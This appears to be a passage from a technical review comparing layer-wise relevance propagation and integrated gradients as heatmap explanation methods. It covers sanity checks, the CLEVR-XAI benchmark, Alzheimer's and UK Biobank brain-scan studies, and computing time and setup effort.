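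The rank correlation and the mean squared difference have the same weakness. Two unrelated heatmaps with averages near zero, each scaled to an average squared value of 1, have a mean squared difference of about $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for IG and the plain gradient, and suspect that noise from gradient shattering is partly responsible. IG's low similarity after randomisation could therefore reflect sensitivity to the weights, noise, or both.

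Neither argument fully answers the case against the α1β0-rule. Noise can let a poor heatmap pass, but that doesn't explain why a clean one fails. The surviving activations explain why a heatmap stays partly the same under random weights, but this explanation doesn't apply to the test with a random class, which leaves all the weights unchanged.

Arras and colleagues offer a defence that does apply to that test. They find it unsurprising that heatmaps for different classes look alike, because an image classifier separates its classes only in the last layer. This can account for some similarity, but it doesn't justify near-identical heatmaps for a picture with a cat and a dog, since the last layer's weights determine which features count as evidence for "cat".

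### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Lapuschkin, one of the inventors of LRP, is a co-author. Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging made gradient-based methods look clearly worse and hardly affected LRP with the α1β0-rule, as expected from the argument about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

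A method such as LRP could pass a bottom-up randomisation test without being sensitive to the layers that separate the classes. According to the rank-one argument, the lower layers fix the pattern of an α1β0 heatmap, so randomising them first should change the pattern even if the upper layers have no influence on it.

The other revision, Efficient MPRT, does not compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the relevance values of each heatmap into bins and computes their entropy $\xi$, which is high if the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy from the original heatmap $e$ to the heatmap $\hat{e}$ of the fully randomised network:

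$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues applied this score to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and found that no method was consistently best. But the entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so a heatmap whose relevance moved from the cat to the dog without changing its values would score zero.

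Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed these, as did the plain gradient.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead attributes the insensitivity to an alignment between heatmap and input that builds up from layer to layer. In its VGG-16 experiment, heatmaps that started from strong and from weak neurons differed notably in the bottom layers. This difference also seems compatible with the rank-one theorem, because relevance from those layers passes through few matrices. The experiment includes the α1β0-rule but not IG, so it doesn't help rank the two methods.

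### The conflict with CLEVR-XAI

The rule that localises best on CLEVR-XAI also has the convergence problem described by the rank-one theorem. Arras and colleagues saw no harm from convergence in their 12-layer network. The network's modest depth cannot fully explain this, because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 in a six-layer network.

That figure is less damaging than it looks, because the vectors in convolutional layers were compared separately at each position. A value near 1 means that the mix of channels at each position is fixed, but the amount of relevance there can still vary, and localisation scores depend on that amount.

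Because the question changes the activations, it also changes the matrices. Suppose the matrix in the earlier example belongs to a question about object A, and a question about object B produces

$$Z' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After many layers, the first matrix puts two thirds of the relevance on A and the second puts two thirds on B, regardless of the answer. Both heatmaps have converged completely, yet each puts most of its relevance on the right object. CLEVR-XAI would give them high scores because its mask depends on the question and is the same for all 28 possible answers.

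The theory and the benchmark are compatible if the α1β0-rule shows where the network responded to the question but not why it scored one answer higher than another. A good test would be to compute the α1β0 heatmap for "yellow" on the scene and question where the network answered "brown" for a yellow ball, apparently because of a brown cylinder nearby. If the heatmap still marks the cylinder, the rule doesn't distinguish between the two answers. If it marks the ball instead, convergence in this network is too weak to matter much.

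## Comparisons on medical and scientific images

LRP with well-chosen rules outscored IG in most of the localisation tests on rendered scenes and photographs, but IG did better in the most detailed comparison on brain scans. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease. The IG heatmap agreed better with earlier findings about the disease.

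On a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, Alzheimer's disease appears as a slight loss of tissue in several places at once, and the sizes of different brain regions tend to vary together. Outlining the relevant part of a scan is therefore much harder than drawing a box around a dog in a photograph. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 studies in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* and noted that a ground truth for explanations is usually unavailable.

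### Alzheimer's disease and the results of 77 earlier studies

Wang and colleagues combined 77 published analyses into a reference map of where Alzheimer's disease reliably reduces grey matter. The analyses, which included 3,817 participants in total, compared the grey matter of patients and healthy people voxel by voxel, a technique called voxel-based morphometry. None of them used the scans on which the network was trained.

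The network classified brain scans from 250 patients and 252 healthy people. The scans showed only grey matter and were aligned to a standard brain. The network had five convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it classified 87% of the scans correctly in cross-validation. Wang and colleagues scored the heatmaps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every scan with a network that had not trained on it, and average the 502 heatmaps into one per method.
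2. Take absolute values.
3. Blur the result with Gaussian kernels of 16 widths, from 1 to 32 mm, and keep an unblurred version as well.
4. Cut each version off at 50 different thresholds, which gives 850 sets of selected voxels.
5. Compare each set $H$ with the reference map $M$ and report the best Dice overlap,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|} .$$

The Dice overlap is 1 if the two sets of voxels are identical and 0 if they share none. The team also ran the test on two artificial datasets of 10,000 scans each, in which they had brightened the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in half of the scans. They made one dataset from a single healthy person's scan and the other from 250 people's scans. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from Guided Backpropagation. The last column shows the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same scans, which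 needs no explanation method.

| Data | LRP | IG | Guided Grad-CAM | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans, map from 77 analyses | 0.502 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.479 |
| Artificial, one person's scan | 0.581 | 0.703 | 0.593 | 0.694 |
| Artificial, 250 people's scans | 0.766 | 0.804 | 0.763 | 0.744 |

IG scores highest in every row. On the real scans, it leads LRP by about 0.05 and needed less blurring, 4 mm against 7 mm. Blurring raised the overlap by up to 0.19 for IG and 0.18 for LRP, so without it the two would score roughly 0.36 and 0.32. IG leads guided Grad-CAM by only 0.01, which means little because Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for these overlaps and each method has just one averaged heatmap.

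The artificial scans are a cleaner test because only the hippocampus differed between the two classes. IG's largest lead over LRP, 0.12, comes from the dataset built on one person's scan. On that dataset, the linear classifier's weights also overlap the altered region better than the LRP heatmap does, although the linear classifier classified fewer scans correctly than the network (87% against 91%). LRP evidently lost information about the location that even the linear classifier's weights contained.

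#### Why the overlap is hard to interpret

The reference map shows where patients and healthy people differ, not which regions the network used. Wang and colleagues expect the two to overlap only if the disease is confined to certain regions and the network concentrates on a limited set of relevant ones. A network can also ignore an affected region that adds no new information. If the map contains 100 voxels and the network uses only 40 of them, a perfect heatmap would mark just those 40 and have a Dice overlap with the map of 80/140, or 0.57. IG's 0.55 could therefore come from a nearly perfect heatmap or a mediocre one.

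Averaging over people also favours IG, because its main weakness on photographs was noise, which blurring reduced. If the noise differs from person to person, averaging 502 heatmaps makes it about 22 times smaller. Errors that recur in every scan, such as relevance along the same anatomical edge, don't average out. The result is therefore good evidence about group-average heatmaps, but one patient's heatmap doesn't benefit from the averaging.

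The LRP and IG settings also raise doubts. For LRP, the team describes a single αβ-rule rather than a composite of rules. For IG, they scale each scan by factors between 0 and 1, which amounts to a black baseline, but they don't state the number of integration steps. They also describe averaging the gradients but don't mention multiplying them by the scan. If their code omits the multiplication too, they tested an averaged gradient rather than IG as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it.

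No one on the team invented either method. Co-author Kerstin Ritter had earlier helped introduce LRP to Alzheimer's research, so the group had no obvious reason to be biased against LRP.

### Evidence against a disease

Evidence against a class matters more in a diagnosis than in most photographs, because healthy tissue suggests that a person is well. Wang and colleagues used LRP software from Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. That group preferred the α1β0-rule, which ignores negative contributions, and argued that counting these contributions can hide small damaged areas surrounded by healthy tissue.

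Suppose the Alzheimer's score has a relevance of 1 and depends on two neurons, one that raises it and one that lowers it. Damaged voxels A and B each supply half of the first neuron's input. B and an adjacent healthy voxel, C, each supply half of the second neuron's input. For simplicity, each neuron divides its relevance in proportion to its inputs.

| Rule at the top layer | A, damaged | B, damaged, next to healthy tissue | C, healthy |
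|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| α = 1.5, β = −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The second rule gives B less relevance than A, although both are equally damaged, but it correctly gives C negative relevance. Wang and colleagues used this rule and then took absolute values, which makes C look like evidence for the disease. LRP might have scored higher with the α1β0-rule or with the signs kept, but they report only this setting. Taking absolute values may also have lowered IG's score.

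### Tissue that is missing

A scan reduced to grey matter is black wherever there is no grey matter. If integrated gradients uses a black baseline, these black areas get no relevance. This usefully excludes the background, but it can also exclude evidence of Alzheimer's disease, because the disease destroys tissue and can leave dark areas in the scan.

For example, a voxel in the hippocampus might have a brightness of 0.6 in healthy people and 0.1 in a patient. If the Alzheimer's logit falls by 2 for each unit of brightness there, more tissue means a lower score. The table shows the relevance IG would assign to this voxel with two different baselines.

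| Baseline | Patient | Healthy person |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Average healthy brain | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Integrated gradients scores the patient's damaged voxel as weak evidence against the disease when the baseline is a black image, but as strong evidence for the disease when the baseline is an average healthy brain. Both results are correct relative to their baselines, but a doctor would almost certainly want the comparison with a healthy brain.

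LRP has the same difficulty. In this linear example, the basic rule gives the same values as IG with a black baseline, and the α1β0-rule gives the voxel no relevance. Subtracting the healthy person's heatmap from the patient's recovers the 1.0 for the basic rule and IG, but not for the α1β0-rule.

Wang and colleagues' tests don't expose this problem. Their artificial disease made the hippocampus brighter, not darker. On the real scans, they averaged the attributions for patients and healthy people together and then took absolute values, so a voxel like this one would still stand out.

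Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, object to a baseline of zeros because zero brightness represents either something other than brain tissue or a fault in the scan. They also consider a baseline of average brightness arbitrary, though they used their participants' average scan as the reference for DeepLift, a related method.

### LRP rules chosen for photographs

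Siegel and colleagues' study helps explain why LRP might lose its lead on brain scans, although it did not test IG. It uses MRI scans of about 45,000 people from the UK Biobank and a much stronger ground truth than a map of group differences.

Researchers trained networks to predict a measurement of one brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Networks could normally predict this measurement from other structures, since people with large heads have large structures throughout. To prevent this, the researchers removed from each measurement whatever they could predict from the rest of the brain. When they deleted the target structure from the scans, the networks' predictions became almost worthless. Any relevance a heatmap assigns outside the structure must therefore be an error.

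LRP made many errors. The team tried the kind of composites that work well on photographs, which use the ε-rule in some layers and the α1β0-rule or the αβ-rule with α = 2 in others. Their heatmaps spread far beyond the target, often into both halves of the brain, and tended to mark places with strong contrast, such as the ventricles (large fluid-filled cavities). SmoothGrad was consistently accurate.

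Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet photographs, using a two-dimensional version of the same network. The ranking reversed, with LRP scoring high and SmoothGrad lower. They conclude that the design of methods like LRP suits photographs but not brain scans.

The two tests also use different ground truths, which may explain part of the reversal. On ImageNet the mask covers the object, which is usually the most conspicuous thing in the picture, so a heatmap that marks whatever stands out would score well. Such a heatmap would fail on a scan where the ventricles stand out but the network has measured the putamen, a small structure with little contrast. If this explanation is right, LRP's high scores on photographs partly reflect how prominent the objects are. The same concern arose when LRP heatmaps for different classes turned out to be nearly identical.

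Gradient × Input, which equals the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks, performed well in the same study, so not every LRP rule fails. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the rules favouring positive contributions cause the failure, because these rules may pull relevance towards edges, they weaken or discard negative evidence, and very bright or dark voxels may inflate relevance in high-contrast areas.

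The second reason matters most when a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. Suppose it starts from an average cortical thickness of 3.0 mm and subtracts 0.5 mm because one stretch looks thin. That stretch alone makes the prediction unusual, yet the α1β0-rule assigns it no relevance. This is a reason to keep negative contributions, contrary to the advice of Böhle and colleagues, who dropped them to make small damaged areas visible. Their argument concerned a diagnosis with two classes, so each approach may be right for its own task.

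In a ReLU network, IG with a black baseline differs from Gradient × Input only because of the biases, so the good result for Gradient × Input also makes IG's lead in the Alzheimer's test more plausible. That result is only weak evidence, though, that IG would have done well on the UK Biobank tasks.

The studies are not fully independent. Ritter co-authored all three brain-scan papers discussed so far except the review by Munroe and colleagues, and Mohamad Habes, who led the Alzheimer's comparison, also contributed to the UK Biobank study. Siegel and colleagues consulted two of LRP's inventors, Montavon and Samek, about their implementation, so a simple mistake in applying LRP is less likely.

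### Heatmaps for six kinds of brain damage

A newer study, *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026), runs both methods on one network but doesn't settle which is better. It used scans of 950 people whose brains pathologists later examined after death. Its networks, each with four main convolutional layers, predicted from the scan whether a person had any of six kinds of damage. The researchers averaged the heatmaps of six explanation methods over groups of people and compared them with maps from voxel-based morphometry.

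The team compared the heatmaps visually, and the paper reports no overlap scores. For tau, a protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease, they saw a clear signal in the temporal lobes with LRP and SmoothGrad. Their own morphometry also showed the strongest tissue loss there. They do not mention IG when describing the temporal lobe signal, which suggests that LRP matched the expected region better than IG did, the reverse of the Alzheimer's result.

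This result is limited evidence. The paper does not state the LRP rules, the IG baseline or the number of integration steps. The morphometry used 512 people from the same group that supplied the training scans, so it is a less independent reference than 77 outside analyses. The methods also often gave conflicting results, and many heatmaps favoured one side of the brain, although these diseases generally do not affect one side more than the other.

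Some of the networks classified too poorly for their heatmaps to be very informative. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people with and without the damage. Random guessing between two classes gives 0.5.

| Type of damage | Balanced accuracy from the scan alone |
|---|---|
| TDP-43 protein | 0.79 |
| Amyloid protein | 0.72 |
| Tau protein | 0.64 |
| Hippocampal sclerosis | 0.56 |
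| Lewy bodies | 0.54 |
| Amyloid in blood vessels | 0.53 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues find it reassuring that the heatmaps for hippocampal sclerosis emphasise the hippocampus, where this damage occurs by definition. But the network hardly detected the disease, so the heatmaps may reflect a faint real signal or may mark the hippocampus for other reasons. The tau result is somewhat better supported, though an accuracy of 0.64 is still modest.

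### How often researchers judge heatmaps by eye

Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, reviewed 32 studies published between 2018 and May 2026. Only four (12.5%) measured heatmap quality quantitatively. The other 28 relied mainly on visual inspection or comparison with known anatomy, or reported no separate check of the heatmaps.

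Judging heatmaps by eye is risky because two explanation methods can support opposite medical conclusions. Siegel and colleagues applied LRP and SmoothGrad to a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, and compared patients with multiple sclerosis to healthy people. According to LRP, the network relied more on the ventricles in the patients, but according to SmoothGrad it relied on them less. A reader who saw only one method's heatmap would find its result plausible.

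Direct comparisons of LRP and IG are probably also rare. Of the 32 studies, five use LRP, four use IG or plain gradients, and 21 use Grad-CAM or a related method. Bhati and colleagues point out that integrating gradients over a volume takes a lot of computation because it has so many voxels, so researchers have a practical reason to use few steps or choose another method.

Showing a volume only as flat slices can also hide differences between heatmaps. Of the 30 studies in which the network processed a whole volume, 29 showed the heatmap this way. Readers cannot see relevance in the slices left out of the figure, whether it marks a real lesion or an error.

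More than half of the 32 studies use MRI, mostly of the brain. Bhati and colleagues advise against applying conclusions from MRI to other kinds of scan without qualification. IG's lead on Alzheimer's scans is therefore a reason to test both methods on a new kind of medical image without assuming that IG will do better there too.

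## Computing time and setup effort

IG needs far more computation than LRP for each heatmap, on both photographs and brain scans. LRP takes one forward and one modified backward pass, while IG with $m$ integration steps takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. However, IG works on almost any network without preparation, while LRP can take a lot of work to set up.

### Counting passes

*A Benchmark Study* (Kowsar, 2026) uses 50 steps for IG and related methods. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The table shows the computing time for 10,000 images, assuming a forward and a backward pass together take 10 milliseconds (ms).

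| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time without batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 minutes |
| IG, 50 steps | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1.4 hours |
| IG, 300 steps | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8.3 hours |

The time given for LRP is somewhat too low, because its backward pass requires more computation than an ordinary one. For example, the γ-rule recomputes the weighted sum of every neuron's inputs with altered weights.

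A graphics processor (GPU) can process many altered copies of an image in one batch. This makes IG much faster on a single image, because one picture rarely uses a GPU's full capacity. Batching also takes more memory, since the GPU must store every copy's activations until the backward pass. A user who runs out of memory can split 300 copies into six batches of 50 and add up the gradients.

LRP remains faster than IG when there are thousands of images to explain, because both methods can use batches. A GPU with room for 50 images can hold 50 different images for LRP or 50 copies of one image for IG.

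### Checking whether the steps suffice

Users can check the number of steps with the completeness error, which measures how far the sum of IG's relevances is from the total it should reach:

$$\text{completeness error} = \frac{\big|\sum_i R_i - (F(x) - F(x'))\big|}{|F(x) - F(x')|} .$$

Suppose the logit is 12 for the image and 2 for the baseline. The relevances should then add up to 10. If 50 steps give 9.2, the error is 8% and the user should take more steps. If 100 steps give 9.7, the error is 3%, which is within the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network that they describe as highly non-linear.

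Meeting the 1% limit that Arras and colleagues set in CLEVR-XAI can take many gradient computations. They tried 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps in turn, so an image that needs 30,000 steps takes 44,300 gradient computations if every attempt starts afresh. Such a strict limit makes sense in a benchmark, where numerical errors would count against IG, but it isn't evidence that ordinary users need this many steps.

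A heatmap can be inaccurate even when its completeness error is small, because errors at different pixels can cancel. For example, if the exact relevances of two pixels are 6 and 4 and the approximation gives 8 and 2, the completeness error is zero. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two heatmaps would probably reveal these errors.

The relative error can also be large when the absolute error is small. If the logits for the image and the baseline differ by only 0.1, a deviation of 0.01 is a 10% error. Some of the images that Arras and colleagues discarded may have failed for this reason.

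More integration steps can't make up for a poor baseline. In CLEVR-XAI, IG performed poorly with a black baseline even though the completeness error stayed below 1%.

### Measured times

Nishankar and colleagues measured the average time each method took to produce a heatmap on one GPU, using images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Method | Networks | Time per heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | all eight | 20.9 ms |
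| Gradient × Input | all eight | 22.1 ms |
| Plain gradient | all eight | 31.9 ms |
| AttnLRP | ViT-B/16 only | 57.4 ms |
| IG | all eight | 479.6 ms |
| LIME | all eight | 1,488.1 ms |
| Occlusion | all eight | 11,011.1 ms |

IG took about eight times as long as AttnLRP. At these speeds, 10,000 heatmaps would take 80 minutes with IG and 10 minutes with AttnLRP. Occlusion took 23 times as long as IG.

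The factor of eight is only rough, because it compares one network with an average over eight networks and the short times in the table look unreliable. SmoothGrad was 11 ms faster than the plain gradient, even though it averages several gradients and so can't need less work. Gradient × Input was also about 10 ms faster, despite doing one more multiplication.

Fixed overhead, such as the time taken to start the software, may explain these oddities. An error of 10 ms in AttnLRP's time would put the factor between 7 and 10, so IG was almost certainly slower, but by an uncertain amount.

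The factor also depends on the number of integration steps, which the paper doesn't give. If there were 50 steps, each took 9.6 ms, less than a third of the time for a single plain gradient. That would be plausible if the software processed the copies in batches.

### Cheaper forms of integrated gradients

The simplest way to reduce computing time is to take more steps only for the images that need them. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 images have a small enough error at 50 steps and the other 2,000 need 300. Running 50 steps on every image and then 300 on the difficult ones takes 1.1 million gradients, compared with 3 million for running 300 steps on every image. The user can also reuse gradients when doubling the number of steps. The 50 points of the first run are among the 100 points of the second, so the second run requires only 50 new gradients.

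Taking the gradients at better points can reduce the number of steps needed. The usual formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, whereas Arras and colleagues took it in the middle. For the function $F(x) = x^2$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, ten steps give a relevance of 1.10 with gradients at the ends and the exact value, 1, with gradients at the midpoints. The gain is less certain in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

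IG can also use shorter steps where the output changes quickly. If the logit rises over the first fifth of the path and then stays flat, placing 40 of 50 steps in that fifth gives the same spacing there as 200 equal steps. Each gradient then gets a weight equal to the length of its step. But the gradients of individual pixels can vary even where the logit is flat, if their effects cancel, so this shortcut can miss some relevance.

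A user who needs only a coarse map can apply IG to the activations of a later layer, as Rao and colleagues did on grids of photographs. The lower layers then run only once. ResNet152 is linear above its last convolutional layer, so IG at that layer gives the exact result in a single step.

#### Networks that need only one step

A ReLU network without biases needs only one step if the baseline is zero, because the gradient is then the same at every point along the path:

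$$R_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(t\,x)}{\partial x_i}\,dt = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

In 2021, Hesse and colleagues proposed networks that compute integrated gradients (IG) in one pass. These networks eliminate IG's extra computing time, but they don't help a user who wants to explain an existing classifier with bias terms. The baseline also has to be zero.

Averaging identical gradients can't remove noise, so although a user would save time, the heatmaps might be as noisy as those of the basic LRP rule.

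### Rules and software for LRP

IG needs only a few calls to the gradient function of an ordinary deep-learning library, which Sundararajan and colleagues present as one of its advantages. LRP needs a propagation rule for every type of layer, so the setup effort depends on whether someone has already programmed the rules for the user's network.

Existing software often lacks these rules. Captum's version of LRP ran on none of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, and the AttnLRP software has attention rules for only one of them, whereas IG ran on all eight.

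Where the AttnLRP software has no attention rules, its general composite is risky because it still produces a heatmap, which the user might mistake for a proper AttnLRP result.

The library Zennit, which Pahde and colleagues used, covers more convolutional networks but needs an extra step before it can recognise the skip connections in ResNets, EfficientNets and DenseNets. EfficientNets also need a special rule for their gates, which multiply features by learned weights that depend on the image.

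Users who program LRP's rules themselves can run into numerical problems. Bermúdez Schettino's master's thesis, *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2022), describes heatmaps in which a few patches had relevance scores several orders of magnitude too high. The same code produced a normal heatmap for a different photograph, so testing it on only one image could have missed the problem.

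Adding a small positive ε to the denominator did not always keep it away from zero. Suppose a neuron's contributions add up to −0.24 and ε is 0.25. The denominator is then 0.01, so a contribution of 0.5 receives 50 times the neuron's relevance. If ε takes the sign of the total, the denominator is −0.49 and the same contribution receives about −1 times the neuron's relevance.

Bermúdez Schettino recommends building automatic checks into the code. An obvious check is whether the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases and ε absorb. This is roughly the LRP equivalent of the completeness error in IG, and it has a similar weakness: relevance can add up correctly and still be assigned to the wrong pixels.

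### What canonisation gains

Many networks also need canonisation before LRP works well on them. This step merges each batch normalisation layer into a neighbouring linear layer without changing the network's output. IG is implementation invariant, so it doesn't need canonisation.

Canonisation is easy in VGG and ResNet networks, where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution. In DenseNets, a ReLU lies between the batch normalisation and the next convolution, so Pahde and colleagues first swap the batch normalisation and the ReLU and change the ReLU's threshold. Merging can also fail at the image border when a convolution that follows batch normalisation pads the image with zeros. The merged bias would then have to vary by position, which standard convolutional layers don't allow.

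Pahde and colleagues tested the effect on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The table compares a composite of the ε-rule and the α1β0-rule with one that uses α = 2. Faithfulness is the average drop in the network's output when blurred patches replace the most relevant regions, and mass accuracy uses bounding boxes. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Network | Composite | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Mass accuracy before | Mass accuracy after |
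|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | α1β0 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | α = 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | α1β0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | α = 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | α1β0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | α = 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | α1β0 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | α = 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

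Mass accuracy improves in seven of the eight rows, by 0.04 to 0.13. Faithfulness improves clearly only on DenseNet-121, the network that takes the most work to canonise. Its heatmaps also become much more stable under small changes to the image. With α = 2, EfficientNet-B0 gets worse on both measures, and Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite doesn't suit the network.

On CLEVR-XAI, Pahde and colleagues report that canonisation raised LRP's mass accuracy on simple questions from 0.75 to 0.83, but Arras and colleagues found no benefit from merging batch normalisation layers and reached 0.85 in their best setting. The two groups may have treated unmerged layers differently. If so, canonisation mainly corrects a poor default. Canonisation also lowered the score of Excitation Backprop from 0.76 to 0.70, so it doesn't always help.

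### Searching for a composite

Choosing the rules takes more computation than canonisation. Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of a VGG-13 network into four groups, tried six values of γ in each, and ran every combination with and without canonisation, for a total of $2 \times 6^4 = 2{,}592$ settings.

High values of γ in the lowest layers gave less noisy heatmaps with better localisation and faithfulness. The value of γ in the layers near the output mostly affected how much the heatmaps differed between classes. No setting was best on every measure, so users have to decide which measure matters most before they can use the search to choose a composite. Pahde and colleagues present these effects as curves and example heatmaps, so it is hard to say how much an ordinary user would gain.

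A search of this size can cancel LRP's speed advantage. On 1,000 images it would take about 2.6 million LRP heatmaps, which require about as many passes as IG needs for 8,600 images at 300 steps. Scoring the heatmaps by removing pixels would add more passes. The search is needed only once per network, though, and users can avoid it by adopting a published composite. Bermúdez Schettino restricted the study to one network and two composites because time and computing power were limited.

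IG has fewer settings than LRP, but each trial takes more computation. Testing three baselines at 50 steps takes 150 passes per image, enough to try 150 LRP settings. On VMamba, IG worked best when averaged over four noise baselines, which also quadruples the computation for every later heatmap.

### When the difference matters

Someone explaining a single photograph will hardly notice whether it takes 0.5 or 0.05 seconds. Speed matters more when a test needs many heatmaps per image. For example, checking whether the most relevant pixels stay the same in 100 noisy copies of an image takes 5,000 gradients with IG at 50 steps, but 100 backward passes with LRP.

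Retraining tests such as ROAR need a heatmap for every training image. At the speeds Nishankar and colleagues measured, computing heatmaps for the 1.2 million images in ImageNet would take almost seven days with IG and 19 hours with AttnLRP, before any retraining starts. Parallel processing does less to reduce this difference for large medical scans, because a GPU may have room for only a few of IG's interpolated copies at a time.

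For a new type of network, setup effort probably matters more than speed. At the measured speed, IG could explain 500 photographs in about four minutes, whereas LRP could not be used until someone had derived, programmed and tested rules for the new layers. That work is easier to justify if many people will use the network or if its owner needs heatmaps continuously.
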